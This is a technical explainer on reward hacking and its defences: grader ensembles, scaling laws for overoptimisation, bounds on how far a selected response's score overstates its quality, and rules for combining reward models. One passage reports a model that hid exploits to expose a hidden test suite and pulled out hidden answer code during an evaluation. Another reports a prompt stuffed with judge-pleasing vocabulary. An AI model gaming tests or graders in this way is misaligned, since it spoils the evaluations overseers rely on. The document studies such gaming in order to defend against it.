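# Defences against proxy gaming: grader ensembles, confidence-scaled audits, correlation monitoring and changing criteria

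## What a proxy score is and why optimising it goes wrong

Proxy gaming means raising a score in ways that do not raise the quality it stands for. It can arise wherever people want something that is hard to measure and reward something easier to measure instead. A school judged by its exam results may raise them by teaching the subject better or by drilling pupils on past papers. Goodhart's law is the usual name for the general worry that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target. The problem is worse in machine learning because developers use algorithms that search for whatever scores highest, often over many thousands of graded outputs.

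A proxy score is the number that developers use to train or select a system. True quality is what they want from an output, whether or not anyone can measure it. Most papers call proxy gaming "reward hacking", but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also lists "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among the names in use.

A grader is anything that gives a proxy score. People can grade, but they are slow and expensive, so developers usually use a model or a program instead. A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences. Annotators pick one of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to score the chosen response higher. Wang and colleagues write that this compresses many context-dependent preferences into one number, and that features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or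 tidy formatting, come to earn points by themselves. A judge is a general language model prompted to grade outputs, and it has its own biases. A verifier is an automatic check of correctness, such as a set of unit tests for a program. Most verifiers, though they look more objective, check only the end result, so a lucky guess with an invented justification scores as high as a sound derivation.

### How a score acts on a model

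The simplest way to use a proxy score is best-of-K selection, which draws K candidate responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model itself unchanged. Researchers call a model's distribution over possible outputs its policy. They measure how far selection or training has moved the policy from the base policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-K, the usual formula is log K − (K − 1)/K, with natural logarithms. This gives about 2.5 for K = 32 and 5.9 for K = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly as K increases.

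Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of responses and the grader scores them all. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Because the advantage is measured relative to the group, developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the case in which a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.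 If one response in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. The calculation doesn't depend on how the response passed, so a trick that fools the verifier is reinforced as strongly as a real solution.

A system can also game a grader through a change to its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judge tended to score highly. The system's precision at finding defects, which was the actual task, did not change. This evidence comes from a single incident in a single-author preprint.

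### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how optimising a proxy score affects true quality. Collecting human labels at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-K with K as high as 60,000 or PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured how the gold score changed.

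The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, flattened out and then fell, a pattern that the field calls overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-K: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the rate at which further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-K, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and any further selection makes the average response worse. The researchers chose the formula using data up to K = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to K = 60,000.

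For example, one of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, though, and the gold score on this one recovered at larger K. The clean curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

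Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, were less prone to overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make overoptimisation worse, which surprised the researchers. A penalty on KL divergence, a common precaution, did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. It worked much like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

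Later work has found similar patterns in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits there too, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in the preprint *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and tested how much additional data helps. The highest gold score that best-of-K could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. (A plain logarithm fits nearly as well.) Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%, so collecting more preference data reduces the problem only slowly.

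All these experiments are limited by using a model's output as the gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may correlate substantially with one another, in which case a proxy would track a gold model more closely than it would track human preferences.

### A worked example with 32 candidates

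Suppose that a response's true quality Q and the grader's error E are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the proxy score is S = Q + E. The system draws 32 responses and keeps the one with the highest S.

The largest of 32 standard normal draws averages about 2.07, so a perfect grader would on average pick a response of quality 2.07. The scores here have a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.41, which makes the winner's average score 1.41 × 2.07 = 2.93. According to Gao and colleagues, a response's expected quality in this case is its score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. That share is one half, so the winner's true quality averages 1.46. The other 1.46 is error, because selecting for a high score selects for error as well as quality.

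The winner's true quality is 2.07, the quality of a perfect grader's pick, multiplied by the correlation r between score and quality, which is 0.71 here. One formal definition of gaming starts from that correlation. Using the imperfect grader lowers the winner's quality by 0.61, and the winner's score is twice its true quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the average overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v is the error's variance and K is the size of the search, if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With v = 1 and K = 32, the bound is 2.63. It is loose in this example, but it shows that the overstatement can grow only slowly with the size of the search.

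In this model, though, the winner's true quality keeps rising as K increases, and is always half its score. Ordinary grader noise can therefore explain why the winner is worse than its score suggests, but not why the gold score falls. That fall must have some other cause.

### What makes true quality fall

One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, then raising the score threshold for selecting responses eventually returns their average true quality to that of the base policy, which erases any gains from moderate selection. This happens because almost every response with an extreme score has an extreme error,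 and the error carries no information about quality. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average true quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

A KL penalty does not fix the heavy-tailed case. A policy can put a tiny probability, c/t, on responses whose score exceeds t, which adds at least about c to the average score. As t grows, the KL divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero, however large c is. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL penalty.

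Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using random token sequences and text from a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one case was ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for adversarial inputs to the larger model. Using the best one for 1% of outputs would have raised the reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search all possible inputs, and other kinds of grader may behave differently, but heavy tails probably did not cause the fall in the gold score.

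Their preferred explanation is that error and quality are not independent. Some responses score well because of the same feature that makes them bad. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Optimisation then moves the policy into a region where the patterns the grader learned no longer hold.

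A very small amount of this is enough to reverse the curve. Suppose one response in a thousand in the worked example contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is −1. The table gives averages for the response that best-of-K selects.

| K | Score, noise only | True quality, noise only | Score, with the trick | True quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
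| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 3.15 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

At K = 32 the trick hardly matters, because about 97% of the pools do not contain it. At K = 1,000 it gets the top score most of the time. A developer who saw only the scores would think the system with the trick was better at every K.

Best-of-K has to find the trick by chance again for every prompt, but reinforcement learning can learn it. Once a response with the trick turns up in a group and earns a large advantage, the update makes such responses more likely, so later groups contain more of them. A trick that began in one response in a thousand can become common this way. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could.

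### When the evaluation is the score

Newer models attack their graders, which corrupts evaluation as well as training. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The suite yields a "50% time horizon", the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). On some tasks the model tried to game the test instead of doing the work. On one, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same software harness.

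The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts. Under its standard rule they count as failures, and the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If METR discards them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range where the suite is reliable. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and it relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

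### Where a defence can act

The four main defences act at different points. Averaging the scores of several graders shrinks the part of the grader's error (E in the worked example) that the graders do not share. In an audit, a person or a trusted verifier checks some of the graded responses and can overturn a grade before it does harm. Developers can also track the correlation between score and truth, which makes the score worth optimising, and stop or intervene when it weakens. Changing the criteria changes the target, so a trick the policy learned under the old criteria may no longer raise its score.

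## Which errors an average of several graders cancels

Averaging several graders' scores works for the same reason that averaging repeated measurements does. If one grader scores a response too high and another scores it too low, their errors partly cancel, but an error that every grader makes on the same response stays in the average at full size. The benefit of an ensemble, a set of graders with one combined score, therefore depends on both the number of graders and how strongly their errors are correlated.

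### The variance of the average error

Suppose n graders score a response on a common scale, and each makes an error with mean 0 and variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two graders' errors. The variance of the summed errors is the n individual variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which average ρσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average error has variance

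(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n).

When ρ = 0, this is σ²/n, the usual result for independent measurements. When ρ = 1, it is σ², so adding graders does not reduce it.

The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent graders, called the effective number:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Pollsters use this correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, who tend to give similar answers. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, a thousand graders are worth less than 2.5 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for information sources in general and called such upper limits "remarkably low". Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ = 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which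 makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones, and ρ = 0.56 among three frontier judges, which makes them worth 1.41.

Estimates of ρ can depend heavily on the correlation measure used. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this in rough numerical estimation, and the same problem applies to grading. Two models' errors on the same question had an average correlation of 0.827, which puts the ceiling at the equivalent of 1.2 independent models. But a few questions with extreme magnitudes inflated that correlation. Measures less sensitive to them gave 0.60 to 0.69, which raises the ceiling to between 1.4 and 1.7.

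### Five graders and 32 candidates

In the worked example, a single grader with error variance 1 chose among 32 candidates, and the winner's true quality averaged 1.46. If an ensemble's average error has variance v, the correlation between its average score and true quality is 1/√(1 + v), so the winner's true quality averages 2.07/√(1 + v).

| Graders | Effective number | v | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
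|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| 2, ρ = 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 5, ρ = 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 2.55 | 1.68 |
| 10, ρ = 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 2.50 | 1.71 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 2.45 | 1.75 |
| 5, ρ = 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 1.77 |
| 5, independent | 5.0 | 0.20 | 2.27 | 1.89 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, five graders already give three quarters of the improvement that an unlimited number would. Halving the correlation helps more than adding graders, since five graders at ρ = 0.2 do better than any number at ρ = 0.4. Better ensembles select winners with higher true quality but lower scores, because less of the score is error, so a developer who compared ensembles by their winners' scores would choose the worst one.

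Afrin and Shihab ran a similar comparison with open reward models and two small language models as generators. Their panel of four reward models, from three model families, had an effective number of only about 1.5. At K = 32, replacing a single reward model with the panel reduced the winner's overstatement (its average score minus its true quality) from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the winner and the best candidate in the pool shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These numbers are only descriptive, because the researchers tested a single panel of four and used another reward model's score as the measure of true quality.

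### Shared error and disagreement

The formula is easier to interpret if each grader's error has two independent parts: a shared part c, identical for all graders, and a part u that belongs to one grader alone. The shared part has variance ρσ² and the grader-specific part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the first alone and divides the second by n:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n.

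Disagreement is the spread of the graders' scores on one response, measured here as the average squared distance from their mean. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it cannot affect the spread. Expected disagreement is therefore

Var(u)(n − 1)/n.

Adding the two expressions gives σ², the error variance of a single grader. So if two ensembles have equally accurate graders, the one whose graders disagree more has less error in its average.

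Suppose five graders have a shared error with variance 0.95 and individual errors with variance 0.05. Their disagreement is only 0.04, but their average error has variance 0.96. If their average score is used to pick the best of 32 candidates, the chosen candidate has a true quality of 1.48, barely better than with one grader. Now suppose five graders have no shared error and individual errors with variance 2. Each is much less accurate than a grader in the first group, and their disagreement is 1.6, forty times as high. But their average error has variance 0.40, and the candidate they pick has a true quality of 1.75.

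The same thing can happen with a single response. If the earlier trick, which earned a score of 10 for a response of quality −1, fools one grader in five and the others correctly give −1, the average is 1.2. The winner among 32 candidates usually scores about 2.55, so the trick seldom wins. If it fools all five graders, the average is 10 and the graders don't disagree. A rule that discarded responses on which graders disagreed would therefore remove the trick when it fools one grader, where it does little harm, but would miss the dangerous case in which it fools all five.

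Graders can also disagree in ways that don't affect which response is selected. One grader may score every response to a particular prompt generously while another scores them all harshly. Afrin and Shihab show that such differences add to disagreement even after developers have put the graders on a common scale overall. They don't change which response wins, because each grader shifts the scores of all candidates for that prompt by the same amount. Without a common scale, the grader with the widest range of scores can dominate the average, and disagreement may mostly reflect differences in units.

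*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists knowledge acquired from similar text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of shared errors. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible answer-key mistakes, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%, so they were not the main source. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families, which suggests that choosing graders from different families is a poor substitute for measuring ρ. Afrin and Shihab prove that the graders' scores alone cannot reveal shared error, so measuring ρ requires some outside evidence of true quality.

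### A bound on the winner's overstatement

The variance describes a typical response, but selection looks for an unusual one. The bound of Afrin and Shihab on the winner's overstatement also covers ensembles that select by average score. In full, it is

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K).

The offset b is the amount by which the graders, on average, overrate all responses to the prompt. It raises the winner's score without affecting which candidate wins. The v term limits the size of the average error that remains once b is removed, and it equals the variance when that error is normally distributed. It includes shared error that varies from response to response. The log K term grows as more candidates are searched.

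The proof needs one condition on the average error z of a candidate: for every number λ, the expected value of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2). This is a precise way of requiring tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The argument then has four steps:

1. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the pool, so it is enough to bound the expected largest error, M.
2. For any positive λ, exp(λ × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λz) over all K candidates. The expected value of that sum is at most K exp(λ²v/2).
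3. Since the exponential function is convex, exp(λM) is no larger than the expected value of exp(λ × the largest error). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives M ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), where it equals √(2v log K).

The candidates need not be independent, which is useful because one model's responses to the same prompt often resemble each other. A similar argument shows that the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2v log K). The offset b does not appear in this bound because it is the same for both responses and cancels.

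For five graders with ρ = 0.4, no offset and K = 32, the bound on overstatement is 1.90 and the actual overstatement is 0.87. The bound on the shortfall is much looser, at 3.80 against an actual shortfall of 0.39. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, with 50,000 prompts each, and overstatement never exceeded 0.557 of its bound. The single-grader example is consistent with this, with an overstatement of 1.46 against a bound of 2.63. Because the simulation used normal errors, it checks the mathematics but not whether real graders meet the condition.

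Part of the gap comes from approximating the largest of K normal draws by √(2 log K). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this is an upper limit, which the true value approaches as K grows. At K = 32, the approximation gives 2.63, while the true value is 2.07. The rest arises because the candidate with the largest error often loses to one of better quality. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows, in a related setting, that real differences between candidates can only reduce the part of the winner's score that comes from chance. The worst case is a pool of equally good candidates, where error alone decides the winner.

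*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) explains why the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The paper studies analysts who run many analyses and report the most striking, and shows that the resulting bias is at most √(2vI), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the errors, a measure of how much the choice reveals about them. For a choice among K options, I is at most log K, and it is lower when quality helps to decide the choice. Deliberate randomness also reduces I. Picking at random from the 8 highest-scoring of 32 candidates replaces log 32 with log 4, which cuts the single-grader bound from 2.63 to 1.67 but also sacrifices some quality.

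The formula also gives the amount of extra search that adding graders can offset. With ρ = 0.4, going from one grader to five cuts v from 1 to 0.52, and the bound returns to its single-grader value of 2.63 at about K = 780. Even with unlimited graders at that correlation, the bound returns to 2.63 at about K = 5,800.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The value of v must satisfy the condition in the proof for every λ, including values that give rare large errors a great deal of weight, so it can be much larger than the variance of the average error. The trick from the worked example affects one response in a thousand and gives that response an error of 11, which raises the overall error variance only from 1 to 1.12. Setting v = 1.12 gives a bound of 3.9 at K = 1,000, but the winner's actual overstatement there was 7.8. The condition requires v to be about 8.8, which gives a bound of about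 11. This bound is correct but of little practical use.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied how other error tails affect best-of-K when true quality has a maximum, as it does for answers that are simply right or wrong. With independent normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score is increasingly likely to be partly due to high quality. The winner's average quality therefore approaches the maximum as K grows. With Laplace errors, the factor is constant, and average quality levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random response, as Kwa and colleagues also found.

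Even normal errors can do worse than that if they are larger on bad responses. The highest scores then come mostly from bad responses that the grader overrated. In the researchers' simulations, this made best-of-K worse than random selection, even in one setting where the scores ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Afrin and Shihab's bound can still hold when this happens, because it limits only the gap between score and quality, and quality can fall without widening that gap.

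Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 stored responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average, and all six involved a set of programming tasks. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at K = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by K = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. These were single reward models, so the results do not show whether an ensemble would have avoided the problem.

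The average of several heavy-tailed errors is still heavy-tailed. If five graders make independent errors, a huge error by one of them is divided by five in the average, but any of the five could make one. Extreme errors in the average are therefore smaller, but in the far tail their probability falls with size at the same rate as for a single grader. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) therefore replaces mutual information with other measures for heavy-tailed errors.

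A developer could avoid assuming light tails by limiting scores to a fixed range and estimating the variance from trusted labels. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee this way and tried it on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of responses. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. In all 855 settings, the guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the score range. They calculated that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

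### When training moves the policy

The bound also depends on where the candidates come from. The offset b and the limit v describe the graders' errors on responses from a particular policy, usually the one used for calibration. Best-of-K draws from a fixed policy, so calibration on that policy's responses remains relevant. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores. The extension requires that, given the search so far, the next candidate's error still averages zero after subtracting the offset and satisfies the same tail condition.

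Reinforcement learning tends to violate that requirement. It reinforces high-scoring responses, which are often ones that the graders overrate. The average error on the next batch is therefore likely to be above zero, and the next update pushes it higher.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a limit on this drift. If the scores have light tails under the base policy, training to a KL divergence of D can raise the average score by at most √(2sD), where s is the counterpart of v for the scores. The same inequality applies to the graders' average error, whose mean can rise by at most √(2vD). For best-of-K, D is about 2.5 at K = 32 and about 10 at K = 60,000, the largest search in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Training can reach a much larger D. At D = 50 and v = 0.52, the average error could rise by as much as 7.2, and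 best-of-K would need about 10²² candidates to reach the same divergence.

If every error stayed normally distributed and independent of quality, this drift would do little harm. In the worked example with five graders, the policy that gains the most score at D = 10 has an average true quality of 3.63 and an average error of 1.89, so its responses are much better than before even though their scores are too high. The drift is dangerous because nobody has checked the graders on the responses such a policy writes. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until K reaches about 1/δ, and that no finite pool can establish what happens beyond its own size. A calibration set of a few thousand base-policy responses will contain almost none of the responses that become common after long training.

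*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, a flaw that a policy can find. Suppose every grader in an ensemble has this flaw. If only one base-policy response in a thousand contains an apology, the flaw makes little difference to the measured variance. If training then teaches the policy to apologise every time, every candidate gets the same undeserved bonus. The error is now in the offset b instead of v, so the candidates' errors may look less variable than before even though all their scores are too high. The graders agree at every stage, so only new trusted labels on the current policy's responses would reveal the mistake.

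## Reward-model ensembles in training and selection

Developers can build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same preference data. They then have to decide how to combine the scores and how to make the models differ enough for the combination to help. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from two 2023 papers. Both tested small reward models, and their conclusions differ on how far ensembles can prevent overoptimisation. Newer papers mostly use the same kinds of ensemble as a baseline.

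### Rules for combining scores

Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the scores that n reward models give to one response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning them into a single score:

- mean: (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n
- minimum: min(R₁, …, Rₙ)
- variance penalty: mean − λ × variance

The variance measures how much the models disagree, and the developer chooses λ. The mean rewards responses with a high average score, even if some models score them very badly. The minimum rewards only responses that every model scores well, so it blocks a trick if at least one model gives the response a low score. The variance penalty starts from the average and subtracts more as the models' disagreement grows.

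In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights to make a single model. If θᵢ stands for all the weights of model i, the merged model has the weights (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n. Scoring a response therefore takes no more computation than it would with one reward model. Averaging works, according to *WARM*, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay "linearly mode connected", meaning that networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, so this method rules out members with separate pretraining. The merged model also gives only one score, so developers cannot use it to measure disagreement.

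Taking the minimum score across an ensemble works properly only if the models' scores share a common zero for each prompt. Training on comparisons doesn't set this zero, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. If one model scores every response to a prompt far lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum and the other models never affect the choice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

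### Three responses under three rules

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt. The first is a plain, adequate answer. The second is a better answer in an unusual style that one model underrates. The third contains the trick from the worked example, which earns 10 points for a response of quality −1. Here the trick works on two of the five models. Bold type marks the response that each rule selects.

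| Response | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.6, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.50 | **1.40** | 1.50 |
| Unusual | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2.2 | 2.20 | 1.00 | **1.92** |
| Trick | 10, 10, −1, −1, −1 | −1.0 | **3.40** | −1.00 | −11.12 |

Only the variance penalty selects the best response, and it does so for any λ between about 0.04 and 1.27. With a larger λ, it selects the plain answer because the models disagree more about the unusual one.

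Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three rules. Imagine an adversary who decides how much weight each model's score gets and wants the weighted average to be as low as possible. Moving away from equal weights costs the adversary β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The adversary's best choice is to make each weight proportional to exp(−Rᵢ/β). The weighted average plus the cost then equals

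−β log[(exp(−R₁/β) + … + exp(−Rₙ/β))/n].

When β is very large, the adversary barely moves the weights, and the formula gives the mean score. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, so the formula gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and this is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 therefore corresponds to β = 1. At that value the formula gives 1.50 for the plain answer and 1.91 for the unusual one, almost the same as the variance penalty, but it gives the trick −0.49 instead of −11.12. Hahami and colleagues point out that nothing in the ensemble can justify a score below the lowest that any member gave. The trick loses either way, but in GRPO a score as extreme as −11.12 would inflate the group's standard deviation and so shrink the differences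 in advantage between the other responses.

### Making the members differ

None of these rules helps if all the models make the same mistakes. Training the members on different data is one way to make them differ. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for example, uses three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample (a random sample drawn from the data with replacement), so each misses some of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data, because models trained on less of it performed worse. Their members differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which determines the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

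Using a different pretraining seed for each member varies much more, since both the initial weights of the whole network and the sample of text it learns from differ. It also takes far more compute, because each member needs its own pretrained language model.

Ensemble members built from the same pretrained model may be too similar for their disagreement to be informative. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained reward models on bootstrap samples and used the models' disagreement to choose which new comparisons to label. This worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to actual error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the fact that all the members came from one language model.

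Running several full reward models also takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers have looked for designs that need less. Some ensembles share a single network and give each member its own scoring layer, or head. Others give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that adapters with different random starting weights were still too alike to give good estimates of uncertainty, so it added a training term that pushes their weight matrices towards linear independence. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, cite earlier work in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. This is consistent with the formula for the effective number of graders, since members that share more of their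 weights probably have more correlated errors.

### Five fine-tuning seeds against a gold model

Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models from the Pythia family. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members. An existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators agree only about 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also made a noisy version of the dataset with 25% of the labels wrong.

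The best-of-K experiments went up to K = 12,500. All three ensemble rules improved on the average single reward model's final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the mean overoptimised and its gold score eventually fell, but the scores for the minimum and the variance penalty did not fall.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. The researchers also compared the selected responses prompt by prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models trained on noisy labels, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice in 57.8% of comparisons for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty, where 50% would mean no improvement. With the largest reward models, the figures were 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty.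 On this measure, best-of-K results differed little between the rules.

The method of combining the reward models' scores made more difference in reinforcement learning with PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, the policy trained on the mean score beat policies trained on single models only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With the largest reward models, the win rates were 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. The results varied by 3 to 4 percentage points depending on the single model used for comparison.

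Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, and its policy improved much less as a result.

The mean probably did worse because the policy trained on it exploited some members' errors. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew by a factor of about 2.5 during training on the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some members scored much higher than others.

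Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Picking the best single model by validation loss would have been difficult, because among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the worst loss did not overoptimise, while some with better losses did.

The sample outputs give a sense of what the gold score measured. When the prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated over and over that the airport was "a major hub". The policies trained on the minimum and the variance penalty wrote less repetitive answers, but placed the same airport 43 and 70 miles from the city. (It is about 14 miles away.)

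### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether pretraining an ensemble's members separately makes it more robust, using reward models trained on human labels instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and summarising news articles accurately. For the news task, the reward model estimated whether the article supported the summary.

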